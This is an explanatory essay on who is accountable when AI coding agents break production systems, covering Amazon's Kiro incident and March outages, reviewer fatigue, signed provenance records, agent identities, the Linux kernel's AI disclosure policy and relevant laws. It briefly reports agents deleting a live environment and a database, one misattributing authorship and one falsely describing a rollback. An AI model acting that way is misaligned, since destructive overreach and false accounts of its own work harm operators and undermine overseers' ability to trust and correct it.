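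In a public rebuttal, Amazon called the interruption "brief" and blamed a role, or set of permissions, that someone had misconfigured. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also confirmed that it now requires peer review for production access.

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". In the same note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper saw two versions of a document for the engineering meeting, and that the later one did not include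 the reference to AI.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

| | Press reports | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in December | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Length of the interruption | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
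| A second incident involving AI | It affected AWS | It happened elsewhere in Amazon |
| AI's part in the March outages | One factor in a trend of incidents | Bad advice in one incident; no AI-written code in any |
| New approval rule in March | Senior sign-off for some AI-assisted changes | No new rule for engineers using AI tools |

The two accounts of the December failure can be reconciled. Both sides agree that Kiro was involved, that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and that the failure affected one service in one region. Amazon denies that AI was the cause, but its statements don't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. If an agent deletes something because it has permissions that nobody meant to give it, both accounts are accurate. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the newspaper was wrong to place the second incident within AWS.

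The accounts of March conflict more directly. Some of the conflict may be about wording, because a change an engineer makes on an AI's advice is AI-assisted even if no AI wrote any of it. The conflict over the approval rule is harder to explain. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, with two reviewers and formal documentation for each change. The reset applies whoever wrote the change, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial of a rule about AI. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the denial. But Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that Amazon specifically denied requiring senior sign-off for junior and mid-level engineers, which contradicts Treadwell's reported note. Amazon may have considered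 the rule and dropped it, though neither side says so.

### The engineer, the approver and the organisation

"User error" puts the responsibility on the person who ran the agent. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, takes the same view: if an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible. That person chose the tool, set the task and could have watched it work. Alexey Grigorev, whose agent destroyed the DataTalks.Club course platform, accepts responsibility. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, quotes him as admitting that he "over‑relied on the AI agent".

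But Grigorev also controlled the account and its safeguards. According to Amazon, its engineer had more permissions than expected, and may not have known that the agent could delete the environment.

The second candidate is the approver. By the newspaper's account, nobody had that job in December. An approver shown a plan to delete a live environment might well have stopped it. The largest of the March outages, which led to 6.3 million lost orders according to NDTV, reportedly followed a change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process. Both cases are reasons to have an approver, at least for rare and dangerous changes.

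The organisation decides what each role permits, which actions need a second person, and how much work its engineers must do. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. An October 2026 memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), called measures such as AI usage and numbers of code changes "deeply flawed". It warned that using them as targets could do harm, but also said they had correlated well with results that matter.

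The organisation is also better placed to learn how agents fail. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it. The interview took place six months after the Cost Explorer incident, so it doesn't show what Amazon knew in December. But a company that has seen this failure can guard against it for thousands of engineers, most of whom will never have encountered it.

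On the public evidence, Amazon bears most of the responsibility for the December deletion. A correctly configured role or a required second approval would probably have prevented it, whatever the engineer asked for. The engineer is still responsible for the task they gave the agent and how closely they watched it. Amazon seems to accept part of this argument. In its statement on the March incident, it said its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have".

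### Approval without time to read

Adding an approver doesn't help much if the approver can't review the changes. Suppose someone at the online shop has an hour a day to approve 30 requests, each with 61 changed lines, the median at the company that He and colleagues studied. At 300 lines an hour, the approver needs about 12 minutes per request and can read only five of the 30. If one of the other 25 causes an outage, the record will name a person who had no realistic chance of preventing it.

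Reviewers can, in principle, refuse to approve changes they haven't read. In practice, a manager who counts merged changes will notice the delay at once, but may never notice if a reviewer approves changes without reading them.

In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), Brandwine predicts that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions will do a good job, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms because so many are false. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that keeping humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". Amazon and IBM both sell AI agents and benefit if customers drop approval steps, but Brandwine's prediction is consistent with the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues measured.

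The usual reply is that naming an approver changes how people behave. An approver who expects to be asked about a failure has a reason to reject an oversized request or demand a better test, and authors prepare their work more carefully when they expect someone to read it. Meta's randomised trial gives this some support. An extra reviewer and a warning led authors to abandon 13% more of the riskiest changes, although the trial didn't measure incidents.

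That works only if the approver has time to read and can refuse without being punished. Otherwise, people may avoid the process. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives. The report found that some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval.

A team could at least let approvers record how they checked a change, with options such as "read in full", "read the payment code only" and "relied on automated checks". Some people would overstate how much they read. But honest approvers would no longer have to imply that they had read code they hadn't, and managers could roughly estimate how much code goes into service unread.

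### Records and identities

An approval is only one part of a provenance record. For the payment code that an agent wrote for the shop in September, a useful record would contain:

- the original request and the engineer's instructions to the agent
- the agent's name, the version of its AI model, and the engineer it was working for
- the tests it ran, including any that failed or that it skipped
- who or what reviewed the code, and which parts they read
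- a *hash* of the code, which is a short string computed from it that changes if anyone alters a single character.

The system that builds the software should write this record and sign it with a digital key that the agent can't use. The author names in ordinary version-control software aren't reliable enough, because whoever submits a change can enter any name. In the OCaml case, the agent credited its work to a developer who hadn't submitted it. With a signed record, an investigator can recompute the hash and confirm that the code in service is the code that somebody approved.

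If one version of a model turns out to mishandle slow responses from banks, the shop can also use the record to list every change that version wrote and check them all. However, the record can't show that anyone understood the code. It also includes the instructions given to agents, which sometimes contain passwords or customers' details, so the shop would have to limit who can read it.

When an agent makes changes directly to a live system, the main evidence is the log of commands. If the agent uses the engineer's account, its commands look the same as the engineer's in the log. Brandwine says every agent at Amazon now has its own identity, so a log entry reads "this agent did this on behalf of Eric" instead of "Eric did this". The aim is partly to make people think about how they deploy agents. A separate identity also lets the operator cut off one agent without locking out the engineer,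 who may be needed for the repair. If the agent starts other agents, the log entries for those agents should name the engineer too, or their actions can't be traced back to a person.

Separate identities also help a team enforce the two-person rule. If an agent submits work from an account that is not linked to a person, the engineer who ran it can approve the request and appear to be an independent reviewer. If the platform records that the agent was working for Eric, it can exclude Eric's approval, as GitHub does for Copilot. It should also reject approval from a second agent that Eric runs, unless the team has decided to accept machine approval for that kind of change.

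### The Linux kernel's policy

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, tried both labels and personal responsibility, and have mainly kept personal responsibility. At a meeting in late 2025, they agreed that a human must be accountable for every change, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The written policy followed with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

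Every Linux kernel contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and report anything it couldn't build or test, but it must never send anything itself.

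By signing off, a person therefore mainly states where the code came from and takes responsibility for it. The sign-off doesn't prove that anyone read the code, and an independent reviewer uses a different line, "Reviewed-by".

The label for AI-assisted changes, "Assisted-by", at first had to identify the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave maintainers little useful information. With the shorter version, maintainers could not have used the labels to trace a fault common to one model. At least one maintainer was already deleting the labels before accepting changes.

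In October, the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 recent changes carried the label, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. A maintainer in the mailing-list thread *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* explained that nobody could enforce the rule, because a contributor could deny using AI and nobody could definitively prove otherwise.

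One supporter of the label wrote in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation* that it helped answer the question "how do I review this patch". Others thought an explanation in the *cover letter*, the message that accompanies a set of changes, would be more informative than the label. The maintainers moved towards this compromise, and the policy online in early November no longer asked for the label.

A reviewer can still learn how the contributor used AI, but that information is no longer kept in the code's permanent history. Someone investigating a fault years later would have to find the original email. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-written code caused the kernel's worst defects. This is a real loss, but a smaller one than it sounds, because most AI-assisted changes had no label, so a missing label didn't show that a change was made without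 AI. The labelled changes were also a poor sample for measuring AI's fault rate, since contributors who follow disclosure rules may be more careful in other ways.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads the project, opposes rules about which tools people may use and wants developers to understand what they submit. The project has also added machine checking. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that developers have obtained funding for several leading AI models to review each change.

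The kernel's approach depends on its maintainers knowing many of their contributors and being free to ignore careless ones. A company can label AI-generated changes more reliably than a volunteer project can, because it controls the tools and can have the agent's account mark each change automatically. Automatic marking still misses code that an employee copies from a chatbot.

### Incident reviews without blame

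Records are most useful when people are willing to explain them. Many operators hold *blame-free incident reviews*, where the team assumes its members acted sensibly given what they knew and asks why the system let the failure happen. An engineer who expects punishment has a reason to leave out embarrassing details, which are often the ones the team most needs.

Amazon calls its process Correction of Error and applies it even to incidents that didn't affect customers. For the Cost Explorer failure, reviewers might ask why the role allowed deletion, why nobody else had to approve the deletion, and why recovery took so long. Each answer should lead to a repair with a named owner and a deadline. People remain accountable for finishing the repairs, and managers can deal with recklessness separately.

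"User error" would be a poor conclusion for a review of this kind, because it leaves only the user's behaviour to fix. Amazon went further than its public wording suggests by changing the rules on production access. If the Financial Times is right that a reference to AI was removed from the document for the March meeting, the final version may have been less useful than the first draft, though the organisers may have removed the reference because they found it was wrong.

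These reviews are harder when an agent made the change. A reviewer can ask an engineer what they were thinking, but an agent's explanation may be invented, as was the false statement by Replit's agent about the rollback. The review therefore has to rely on the log, the instructions and the permissions.

### What law and standards require

Companies can't decide all of this themselves, because several laws and standards regulate changes to software. None of the main ones requires a person to read every line.

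| Rule | Who must follow it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Companies listed in the US | In force since 2002 |
| Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, version 4.0.1 | Businesses that handle card data | Published in June 2024; all requirements apply |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
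| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the accounts personally. It doesn't mention code review, but auditors examine changes to accounting software because a faulty change could misstate the figures. An auditor might choose 25 changes and ask to see the request, the test results and the approval for each. Under US auditing standards, auditors should also consider whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it well. But an approval without comments from a qualified engineer looks the same in the sample whether or not the engineer read the code.

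The card standard is more specific. It requires a business to review its custom software for security flaws before release, by hand, automatically or both. If people do the review, they must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and management must approve the result. Every change to a production system also needs a documented reason, security testing, a plan for returning to a secure state, and approval by authorised parties.

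An AI reviewer could therefore do the code review, but somebody would still have to authorise the release. The standard was written with human authors in mind and doesn't settle whether an engineer who ran an agent counts as the author. The cautious reading is that they do, so a colleague should review the work.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify all changes to their computer systems. Its detailed rules require the people who approve changes to be independent of those who request and carry them out. On a natural reading, an engineer at a bank can't approve their own agent's work. The Act also makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing its technology risk, so a board can't pass all of that responsibility to the person who approved a change.

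The Cyber Resilience Act now requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send fuller details within 72 hours. A company with good provenance records can find the affected versions much faster. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to assess security risks, test their products regularly and keep technical documentation. The Act generally wouldn't cover the invented shop's website, but it would cover software that the shop sold to others. A separate EU directive on product liability covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for certain harm that defective products cause to individuals, and victims do not have to prove negligence.

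Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, but these don't include ordinary coding agents, such as one that fixes a discount or resizes a database. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Writing software isn't on the list. The rules for the listed purposes were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

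The list does include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's introduction describes these as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure or people, such as fire-alarm controls in a data centre. An agent built for that purpose could count as high-risk. More often, a coding agent will write part of a high-risk product, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 then applies to the ranking software, and its provider must also have procedures for managing modifications to it. The people overseeing that software must be able to recognise their own tendency to trust its output too much. The Act places no similar duty on a company whose engineers approve a coding agent's changes without reading them.
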